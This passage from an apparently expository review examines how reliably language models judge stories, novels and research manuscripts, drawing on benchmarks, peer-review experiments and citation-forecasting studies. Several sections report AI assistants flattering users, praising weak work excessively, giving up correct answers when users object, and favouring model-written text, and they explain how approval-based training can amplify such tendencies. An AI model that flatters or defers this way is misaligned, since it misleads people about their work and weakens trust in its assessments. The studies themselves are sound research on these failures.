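The readers' average ratings were also noisy, because each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. Tutone and colleagues do not report how well readers agreed with each other. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.25, as two investors' scores did in the startup competition, a judge that perfectly predicted the readers' shared opinion would correlate with their average ratings at only about 0.65.

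The ceiling effect cannot explain the result for surprise, though. Llama's surprise scores were slightly further from the maximum than its elaboration scores, yet they were unrelated to the readers' ratings. Llama's creativity scores also seem to reflect a different idea of creativity from the readers'. They correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and were unrelated to its surprise scores, while the readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value.

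Llama was the only judge in this study, and it is older and weaker than the models that wrote the stories. Tutone and colleagues say other models may show self-preference to different degrees.

### Choosing between two stories

Asking a model to pick the better of two stories avoids the problem of scores bunching at the top of a rating scale. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from the same Reddit forum, counting the story with more upvotes as the right answer. The researchers kept a pair only if the gap in upvotes was at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. They also made sure that the longer story won about half the time.

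Of ten models not trained for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with readers' choices 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and the smallest models scored about 58% to 60%. Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs from the forum. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a single graphics card. The best of the trained models reached 78%, so training on readers' choices helped more than using a much larger general-purpose model.

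Upvotes are a rough measure of quality. Reddit shows vote totals and puts popular posts near the top, so early votes may attract later ones, as early downloads did in Music Lab. Vote totals also do not show how often two readers would agree on which story in a pair is better. In some of the instructions they tried, the researchers asked the untrained judges to predict upvotes rather than choose the better story.

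A second experiment suggests that much of this skill was specific to the forum. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best trained model ranked them. The researchers then showed 46 British and American readers the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt. Readers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. If the model's scores had a correlation of even 0.3 with an individual reader's opinion, the top-ranked story should have won about 85% of the time, assuming normal distributions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, perhaps because 64 stories by similar models differ less in quality than stories by different people.

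### When neither text has obvious errors

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, deliberately made it harder to choose between texts by discarding those with factual inconsistencies or serious grammatical errors. The remaining texts differed mainly in originality, style and emotional effect. The benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, in 51 genres ranging from fantasy to product manuals. Three annotators scored each text, and a pair qualified only if at least two preferred the same text.

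The 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%, when guessing would give 50%. The best result was 68.7%, by ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro on the English pairs. Under the selection rule, at least two of three annotators agreed with the final label on every pair, so the average annotator matched it at least 67% of the time, which is a rough human benchmark. Only Doubao-1.5-Pro beat that minimum, and only in English, though the comparison favours the annotators because their own scores decided the labels.

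On fiction alone, the judges matched an average of 53% of the labels in English and 66% in Chinese, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80%. The English labels must follow some pattern that most judges missed, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained on human preferences, matched 90% of them. This is so even though only four annotators produced the labels and some were not native speakers, which could have made them less reliable. The pattern may not be literary merit. For example, the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, and a trained model could exploit a difference like that.

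The same trained model reached 81.8% across all the English pairs. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the model writing out its reasoning before it scores a text. This explanation is doubtful, since two other trained models that reason first scored only 57% and 63% in English. Untrained judges that reasoned at length did no better than those that didn't, and in LitBench, training a model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

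Some of the judges' errors were systematic. On English plays and scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three were right only 17% of the time. The published percentages imply only about 23 scripts, so the exact figures mean little, but random guessing would rarely produce such low scores. These judges seem to have shared preferences in dialogue that differed from the annotators'.

### Asking again in the opposite order

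Chen and colleagues reused 263 of these pairs to test newer judges, and showed each pair in both orders. Some judges often picked the text in the same position both times. A judge that does this is right exactly once on that pair, so readers can calculate its accuracy on the remaining pairs from the published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where it picked the same position twice | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
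|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |

A novelist choosing between two openings can also ask a model twice, swapping the order the second time, and ignore the answer if it changes. This would have helped with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although its 72% comes from only about 100 pairs. It would hardly have helped with Kimi-K2.6, which almost always chose the same text in both orders but often chose the one the annotators had rejected. Getting the same answer twice is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

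GPT-5.2 ranked near the bottom, and using a rubric raised its accuracy only to 57%. Newer models may do better, but how well a model did on other tasks was a poor guide to its accuracy here.

An accuracy of 58%, about the average in this test, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25. Suppose that these annotators' preferences decided which books succeeded, and that 9% of books did. If a judge with this accuracy rejected 80% of the books that would fail, a rejected book's chance of success would fall from 9% to about 7%. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the benchmark left out close calls and sales depend on much more than the annotators' taste.

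### Professional writers as the standard

Chen and colleagues describe the 11 annotators behind these pairs as professional writing evaluators. They came from an annotation service, passed a test in which they critiqued sample texts, and took eight hours of training. The selection criteria did not require them to have worked as writers or editors.

In an earlier study, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had ten creative writing experts apply a set of creativity tests to 48 short stories, making more than 2,000 individual judgments. Professional writers wrote 12 of the stories, which came from the *New Yorker*, and models wrote the other 36. According to *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), the professionals' stories were three to ten times as creative as the models' by the experts' results. The researchers also had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude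 1.3 apply the tests. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing assistant developed with writers, summarises the result as showing that models of late 2023 could not evaluate writing with these tests.

Lay readers may judge models' stories differently from professionals. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* included non-experts among its raters and reached a much more favourable conclusion about models' stories, which its authors attribute to differences in method. The volunteers in Tutone and colleagues' study also thought models wrote about as well as people, but they compared newer models with amateurs on Reddit. A model whose ratings matched one group's could mislead a novelist about the other's. A novelist who wants an agent needs to know what professionals think, while one who plans to self-publish may care only about readers.

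*RAVEL* (2026) reports by far the best result for a model judge among the tests that used people with a writing background. Thirty-six such annotators rated model-written texts from 1 to 5, and the judge then had to say which of two texts they had rated higher. It was right 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, but it also had a high-quality reference text to compare the two texts with. On the task of writing a whole piece from scratch, the reference raised the judge's accuracy by 36 percentage points. Without it, the judge would have been right about 56% of the time, close to the figures from WritingPreferenceBench.

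This suggests that models can identify which of two texts is closer to a good example, but are poor at recognising a good text without one. An editor at a publisher of formulaic romances could supply a suitable example, but a novelist usually cannot, because the finished version of her book does not exist yet. If she used a similar published novel instead, the model would rate her manuscript higher for resembling it.

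A larger sample of working professionals comes from marketing. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work for the AI company Springboards.ai, asked 678 people in advertising, marketing and strategy to choose between short campaign ideas and insights from 16 models, and collected 11,012 choices. Three model judges compared the same pairs, using three different sets of instructions. The researchers then ranked the models by the professionals' choices and by each model judge's.

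The judges' rankings of the 16 models correlated with the professionals' rankings at between 0.04 and 0.63, depending on the judge, the instructions and the type of idea. Agreement was highest for Claude 4 Sonnet judging deliberately wild ideas and lowest for Gemini 2.0 Flash judging short insights about a brand. With only 16 models, a correlation must be above about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and only 5 of the 27 correlations were that high.

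The test was hard because the professionals saw little difference between the models. They would have preferred the top model to the bottom one only about 61% of the time, so chance alone could have reordered much of their ranking. The test also measured agreement about which model has better ideas on average. A judge could do well on it and still be unreliable about a single idea, which is what someone with one campaign or manuscript wants assessed.

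In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), 28 writers from creative writing programmes and 131 lay readers compared human and AI-written passages with the same content, without knowing which was which. Having current language models judge the same pairs would show whether their choices match those of the writers or the lay readers when the two groups disagree.

### From short stories to whole books

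The stories in LitBench average 550 words, and the model-written stories in Tutone and colleagues' study were at most 500 words long. A 90,000-word novel is more than 160 times as long as the average LitBench story. Its success may depend on whether the middle drags or the ending resolves what the first chapter set up, and tests on such short stories don't measure either of these.

For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a model with 8 billion parameters, on readers' reviews. Its evaluations of whole books matched human ratings better than GPT-4o's did, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). The survey suggests that training data from the right field may matter more than a model's size, as LitBench also found for short stories.

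The result is less useful to a writer with an unpublished manuscript. Reviewers write about books that someone chose to publish or post, and mostly about books that attracted readers. Few of the manuscripts that agents reject are ever reviewed, so a model trained on reviews may be poor at telling a publishable novel from an unpublishable one, even if it can tell a four-star book from a three-star one.

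### Predicting a book's reputation or sales

Researchers were predicting readers' opinions of novels from the text before chatbots existed. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) used a survey in which about 14,000 people rated 401 recent bestsellers, in Dutch or translated into Dutch, from "definitely not" to "highly" literary. Statistical models predicted these ratings for 369 of the novels from a thousand sentences of each, without the title or the author's name.

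*Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) compared such models with people. Readers rated short anonymous fragments of eight of the novels, and most ranked the books in an order somewhat similar to the survey's. For six of the eight, the models' predictions were closer to the survey ratings than the readers' ratings were. The models had an advantage because they had learned from the survey's ratings of other novels, while the readers had only their own taste. Still, the results show that the style of a passage carries information about a book's literary reputation.

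The survey's ratings measured literary reputation, not sales, and every novel in it was already a bestseller. A model could predict these ratings perfectly and still be unable to predict which manuscripts would sell.

*Analyzing Social Book Reading Behavior on Goodreads* (2018) used people's behaviour on Goodreads, a book-reviewing website, to predict Amazon bestsellers. This method might help a bookseller decide what to stock, but it can't be used on an unpublished novel, which has no readers on Goodreads. The study cites an older paper, *Success with Style* by Ashok, Feng and Choi, which tried to predict novels' success from their writing style.

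A current language model tested on published novels could recognize them, the same problem VCBench had with famous founders, and removing the author's name would not disguise a well-known plot. A fair test would follow the Kickstarter tournament and use manuscripts that writers are about to submit.

None of the tests described here did this or used real submissions to agents or publishers, so they don't estimate how many publishable novels a model would reject. If one manuscript in a hundred found a publisher, researchers would need about 14,000 submissions to collect the roughly 140 successes needed for a usable estimate.

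## Model reviews of research manuscripts

Some large machine learning conferences publish scores, written reviews and decisions for thousands of manuscripts, including rejected ones, and researchers can later count each manuscript's citations. They can use these records, which have no equivalent at literary agencies, to test a model's diagnoses and verdicts on the same kind of work and compare both with those of human reviewers.

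### How often two committees agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two independent committees judge each one. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

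| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures give a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This slightly overstates the agreement, because authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and those papers are counted as rejected by both committees. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

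A rejection was therefore a weak predictor of the next committee's decision, lowering a paper's chance of acceptance from about 23% to 15%. By that point the author has also done most of the work, so the stopping rule needs to count only the work of revising and resubmitting. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other venues, including several that they consider top-tier.

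The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence trace the disagreement to personal opinion. They model reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i* as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how lenient the reviewer is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once they had removed differences in leniency, personal opinion made up half of the remaining variance. The true share may be larger. If single reviewers agreed at 0.5, the averages of two panels of three should correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' scores in 2014 correlated at only 0.55.

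### Which points models raise

Early research on model reviewers looked at their comments. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2024), Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on full papers and checked how many of its points human reviewers had also made. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. The overlap averaged 31% for papers from *Nature* journals and 39% for papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. Of 308 researchers who received such feedback, 57% called it helpful. Overlap measures agreement, so it does not show that the shared points were correct.

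Newer models and human reviewers still emphasise different things. Zhu and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote more about novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini wrote more about experimental rigour and technical implementation. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three more recent models with human reviewers. The models' reviews more often criticised missing comparisons with existing methods, and the human reviews more often criticised computing costs.

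The AAAI-26 pilot tested model comments during live reviewing. Among survey respondents, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from a model, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have influenced their answers.

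In a more limited trial run by ICLR's organisers in 2025, a model commented on about 20,000 human reviews, and reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. According to Zhu and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers made changes, and the revised reviews were about 80 words longer and more informative. This shows that a model can help a reviewer write a better review, but the model did not judge the papers.

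### Do models score weak papers too high?

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to be critical and gave it a sample paper for each possible score. It still averaged 6.86 out of 10, while the human reviewers averaged 5.70. The gap was widest for weak papers. For ICLR papers with an average human score of 3.5, the model's score was 2.48 points higher on average, while for those with a human average of 7.5, it was 0.34 points lower.

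A judge that gave nearly every paper a 7 would produce the same pattern, and GPT-5-mini came close to doing that. Its average score rose only from 5.98 to 7.16 as the human average rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

Zhu and colleagues also converted the scores into decisions. They set the pass mark at 5 because most accepted papers at ICLR are posters, and at least 95% of posters had an average human score above 5. The model would have passed 479 of the 500 rejected papers in the sample, mainly because it scores more leniently than human reviewers, which makes a pass mark based on their scores too low. A mark of 6 or 8 would have failed many more papers.

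The same results allow a rough check of the model's negative verdicts. GPT-5-mini failed 27 of the 800 papers (500 rejected papers and 300 posters), and ICLR had rejected 21 of those 27 (78%). Rejected papers made up 63% of the 800, so a failing score was some evidence that ICLR had rejected the paper, but the model very rarely gave one.

GPT-5-mini's training data may also have included some of these papers and their public reviews. The researchers prompted the model to check for this and discarded a review if the answer was yes, but a model's answers about its own training data are unreliable.

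Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez avoided this problem by using ICLR 2026 papers, which were submitted after their three models' training data ended. They chose 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals (papers selected for a talk) on similar topics. The table shows the median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
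| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones by more than chance would explain. Gemini was lenient throughout and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. The other two showed no detectable leniency towards rejected papers or posters, and were harsher than people on orals. Recent models therefore do not all overrate weak papers, but an author who gets a 6 needs to know which model gave it, because 6 was Gemini's typical score for a rejected paper and GPT-5.4's typical score for an accepted one.

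None of the models separated orals from posters, although the human scores did. The comparison favors the human scores because the conference used them to make its decisions. A fairer test would compare the models with a second set of human reviewers, who might not have done much better, given how little the NeurIPS committees agreed about the best papers. The study also reports differences between groups rather than the share of papers on which each model would have made the right decision.

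Leniency may already be affecting real decisions. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found reviewers used AI help for at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

Self-preference could also make model reviews less reliable as more authors write with models. In a simulated conference described in *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave model-written papers an average score of 6.21 and human-written papers 5.94. That small gap led to acceptance rates of 78% for model-written papers and 49% for human-written ones. Self-preference would explain the result, but so would a real difference in quality.

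### Finding errors and predicting decisions

Biswas and colleagues, who ran the AAAI-26 pilot, also tested how well their system diagnoses problems. They had a language model plant 783 flaws, one at a time, in papers accepted by the previous year's conference. The AAAI system reviewed each altered paper in five stages, each looking for one kind of problem. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. For comparison, the researchers asked for a review with a single prompt, which is closer to what an author does when pasting a paper into an assistant. A judge model checked whether each review had identified the planted flaw.

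| Where the flaw was | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the methods or mathematics | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| The problem and how the paper frames it | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance and relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

A single prompt missed more than half of the flaws, so an author shouldn't take a clean review as evidence that a paper is sound. The full system was much better at finding correctness errors than problems with a paper's significance. Its significance stage found 53% of those problems, but the final review included only 45%.

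These percentages measure only recall, and the survey respondents thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely than human ones to contain technical errors. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. When someone alters one passage of a finished paper, the rest of the text may contradict it, whereas an author who makes a real mistake usually believes it and writes the rest of the paper to match.

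Liu and Shah's small test and *PRISM* gave broadly similar results for diagnosis. Verdicts have no equivalent percentage because the "right" decision on a paper, unlike the presence of an error, depends partly on which committee reads it. A model that perfectly imitated one of the two NeurIPS committees would still have disagreed with the other on 23% of papers.

A model can also match reviewers' verdicts without finding any errors. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called SciJudge to predict citations from titles and abstracts alone. They then tested it on 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, again showing it only titles and abstracts, so it could not check the proofs or the full experiments and results. The 30-billion-parameter version picked the paper with the higher review score 88.5% of the time.

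That figure is too high to apply to random pairs of papers. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' final scores correlated at 0.59. A judge that perfectly predicted what the two sets of scores had in common would correlate with either set at √0.59, or 0.77, and would put about 78% of random pairs in the same order as that committee did. If ICLR's reviewers are about as consistent, the pairs in the test must have been easier than random ones, or the model must have recognised some of the papers. Still, the result suggests that topic and framing influence reviewers' scores a good deal, or at least correlate with whatever does. A low score from such a judge may be a sign that reviewers will dislike the paper, but it gives the author no reason to doubt her results.

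### Forecasting citations

Acceptance reflects the opinion of a few reviewers, whereas citations show whether other researchers used the work. Human reviewers predict citations poorly. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the logarithm of the papers' citation counts seven years later, using the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, which corresponds to putting 57% of pairs of papers in the right order.

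Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Part of the difference comes from selection, as in the Nigerian competition, because accepted papers all have high scores. If the relation among the rejected papers held for all submissions, the correlation among accepted ones would be about 0.15, assuming normal distributions. The observed 0.05 is lower, but only by about as much as chance could explain. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better (0.25) than their scores did. They suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and also attracted citations.

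Models have done much better than this on the easier task of choosing which of two papers has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained SciJudge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. On 1,000 new pairs, the 30-billion-parameter version was right 82.7% of the time. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. GPT-5.4, which had no special training, scored 81.6%.

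These pairs came from papers published up to 2024, so a recent model's training data may have included information about which papers had become famous. SciJudge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs. This is better evidence that it can predict a paper's success, although papers that recent have had time to attract only early attention.

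In one published example, SciJudge's written reasoning is mostly about the topic. It chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay useful for longer. But topic does not explain all of the improvement from training, because the models' accuracy still rose by 8 to 12 percentage points when the researchers paired papers by the same academic, or papers on closely matched topics.

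Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, later used SciJudge to compare model-written research proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from records of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. To check SciJudge, two experienced researchers judged which proposal in a pair would have more impact. Excluding ties, SciJudge agreed with 46 of their 60 answers (77%). The two researchers agreed with each other on 12 of the 15 pairs that both had judged.

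With only sixty answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 65% to 86%, even if the answers were all independent. Some of the comparisons may also have been easy, because in the main test SciJudge preferred the reference to GPT-4.1's proposal 96% of the time. If the two researchers also usually preferred the references, a rule that always chose the reference could have agreed with them about as often as SciJudge did. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures agreement between forecasts and doesn't show whether they were accurate.

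Even an accurate forecast of citations would be an imperfect measure of a paper's merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations don't capture a paper's use in industry, public policy and teaching. Tong and colleagues add that some influential papers attract few citations at first. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and they can only cite papers they have come across. Acceptance at a well-known conference brings a paper more readers, so its citations reflect the committee's decision as well as its merit, much as early downloads in Music Lab brought songs more listeners.

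A few papers also receive far more citations than the rest, a distribution that *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) describes as heavy-tailed. As with startups, a judge could order most pairs correctly and still reject the paper that turns out to matter most. NeurIPS's human reviewers did something similar in 2014, when they rejected a paper that by 2021 had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

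## How verdicts change with the wording of the request and the text

The novelist can ask about the same chapter in many ways. She can say that she wrote it or that a stranger did, mention that she left her job to finish it, or demand brutal honesty. A judge that responded only to the chapter's merits would give the same verdict each time. A change of wording can raise or lower every work's score by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking intact, or it can change the ranking.

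### Authorship, hopes and money already spent

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They kept each text the same but added a sentence in which the user said they had written it, had not written it, liked it or disliked it. Feedback was more positive when the user said they had written or liked the text, and more negative in the other two cases. Telling an assistant that a stranger wrote a chapter may therefore make its feedback harsher than the chapter deserves. The assistants date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different today.

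An experiment on whether a user's stated hopes sway a model's estimates needs both an optimistic user and a pessimistic one. In one item in *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of dishonest behaviour by AI models, the user mentions a plan to invest in an AI company, which will pay off only if "the AI bubble" does not burst soon, and then asks for a probability. The test compares the answer with the same model's estimate when the user mentions no plan. But in an earlier trial, every model also gave a lower estimate to a user who was betting against the boom. If the models had simply been agreeing with the user, their estimates would have moved in opposite directions for the two users.

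Money already spent should not affect a decision to continue a project. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test of whether it affects a decision model called Jev, using a classic problem about whether to invest more in a project. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but the average probability it gave to investing rose from 1% when no money had been spent to 6% or 7% when the company had already spent some, depending on which answer the researchers listed first. In an edited version of the problem, the probability rose from 0% to about 9%. A user who saw only the answers would not have noticed the effect, but a shift of this size could change a closer decision.

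Background information about the user can also change a model's verdict. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, some of them about the user's own work. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text on another subject lowered it slightly. A founder whose assistant remembers months of conversation about her company may therefore get a kinder answer than she would in a fresh chat.

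A model may also change its score when the user objects. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when the user expressed doubt. A manuscript has no correct score to check against, so a model that raises its score from 5 to 7 after a complaint could be correcting a mistake or deferring to the user. A novelist can test this by submitting the same manuscript in two new chats and objecting, without giving reasons, that the score is too low in one and too high in the other. If the score moves in the direction she suggests both times, neither change is evidence about the book's quality.

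### Praise out of proportion to the work

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, separate praise from agreement, since a model can disagree with someone and still call their argument brilliant. They consider praise excessive when it is more than the contribution deserves, given what one would expect from that person. For example, a five-year-old deserves strong praise for solving a simple sum, but an engineer does not.

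The measure has three steps. A language model first finds each sentence that praises the user, the user's effort or the result, and rates how strong the praise is. These ratings add up to the observed praise *P*. The researchers then estimate the warranted praise *W* from the quality of the contribution *V* and the person's expected ability *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

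Here σ is an S-shaped curve, so warranted praise rises as people exceed expectations but eventually levels off. The excess is *P* − *W*, or zero if the praise falls short of what is warranted. The researchers calculate it separately for the person, the effort and the result, and combine the three with weights. They fitted the weights and the curve to their own judgments of 1,000 replies.

In pairs of replies where the researchers had labelled only one excessive, the measure gave that one the higher score 92% of the time. GPT-5.4, asked directly to judge the replies, was right 70% of the time. The measure reached 84% against the labels of two experienced schoolteachers who had no part in designing it. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.58), so where praise becomes excessive is partly a matter of taste.

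| Model | Replies with excessive praise | User's statement alone | Followed by "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 30B did worst. (GPT-5.4's overall rate may be an error, because its rates for the two conditions average about 11%. For the other three models, the average matches the overall rate.)

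Asking "What do you think?" increased excessive praise for the same contributions in all four models. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models may treat the question as a request for reassurance. A question about quality may simply produce more comments about quality, some of them excessive, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because when asked, Claude praised users slightly less often overall but gave excessive praise more often.

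The subject mattered even more than the question. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry problems and 42% of replies about moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, the rate was 54% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for DeepSeek. Moral arguments don't have correct answers the way chemistry problems do, and novels are closer to moral arguments in that respect. The most common form of excessive praise was calling an ordinary contribution insightful or original.

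Praise was also a weak indicator of quality. The researchers sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

### How training can produce sycophancy

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare two replies and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a reward *r*, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher rewards. The usual assumption is that people choose reply A over reply B with probability

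$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 59% of the time, the flattering reply's reward is higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by *e*^(0.36/β). With β at 0.1, a model that at first flattered half the time would end up flattering about 97% of the time. Real training may not reach this limit, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters could become a strong tendency in a model.

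Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how strongly people prefer replies that agree with the user, using three public collections of human choices. When two replies differed in how far they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The replies also differed in other ways, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple theory that raters teach models to flatter. However, a model could still learn to agree in general from the many cases where agreement was deserved.

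Developers also use language models in place of human raters, which may be another cause of sycophancy. In one study, researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small Llama model with scoring rubrics that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the result shows that a badly written rubric can cause sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

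The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway.

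### What developers tell their models to do with weak work

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. When users ask for a critique of their work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and act as a firm sounding board, rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". It may acknowledge a user's opinion, but it should not change its own position just to agree.

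Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It should give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, though it can choose what to emphasise and phrase them kindly. Users may also ask for blunt or harsh feedback. On this view, harshness is a matter of style, so a blunt answer should contain the same assessment as a gentle one.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Asking "What do you think?" increased excessive praise, which should not have happened under either set of rules. Even a model that followed both documents perfectly could sincerely report a forecast that is no more accurate than the base rate.

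### Does asking for harshness improve the ranking?

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had six small and medium-sized models score 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, first with an ordinary prompt and then in the role of a strict judge. They compared the scores with human ratings. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which combines the judge's average shift from the human ratings with its disagreements about particular works:

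$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average shift})^2 + \text{variance of the remaining differences}$$

The last column uses this formula to remove the average shift. It is approximate, because the published figures are averages over six models.

| Works and prompt | Average score | Rank correlation with people | Typical error | Error without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, human ratings | 3.49 | | | |
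| Essays, ordinary prompt | 3.35 | 0.504 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Essays, strict judge | 2.73 | 0.499 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
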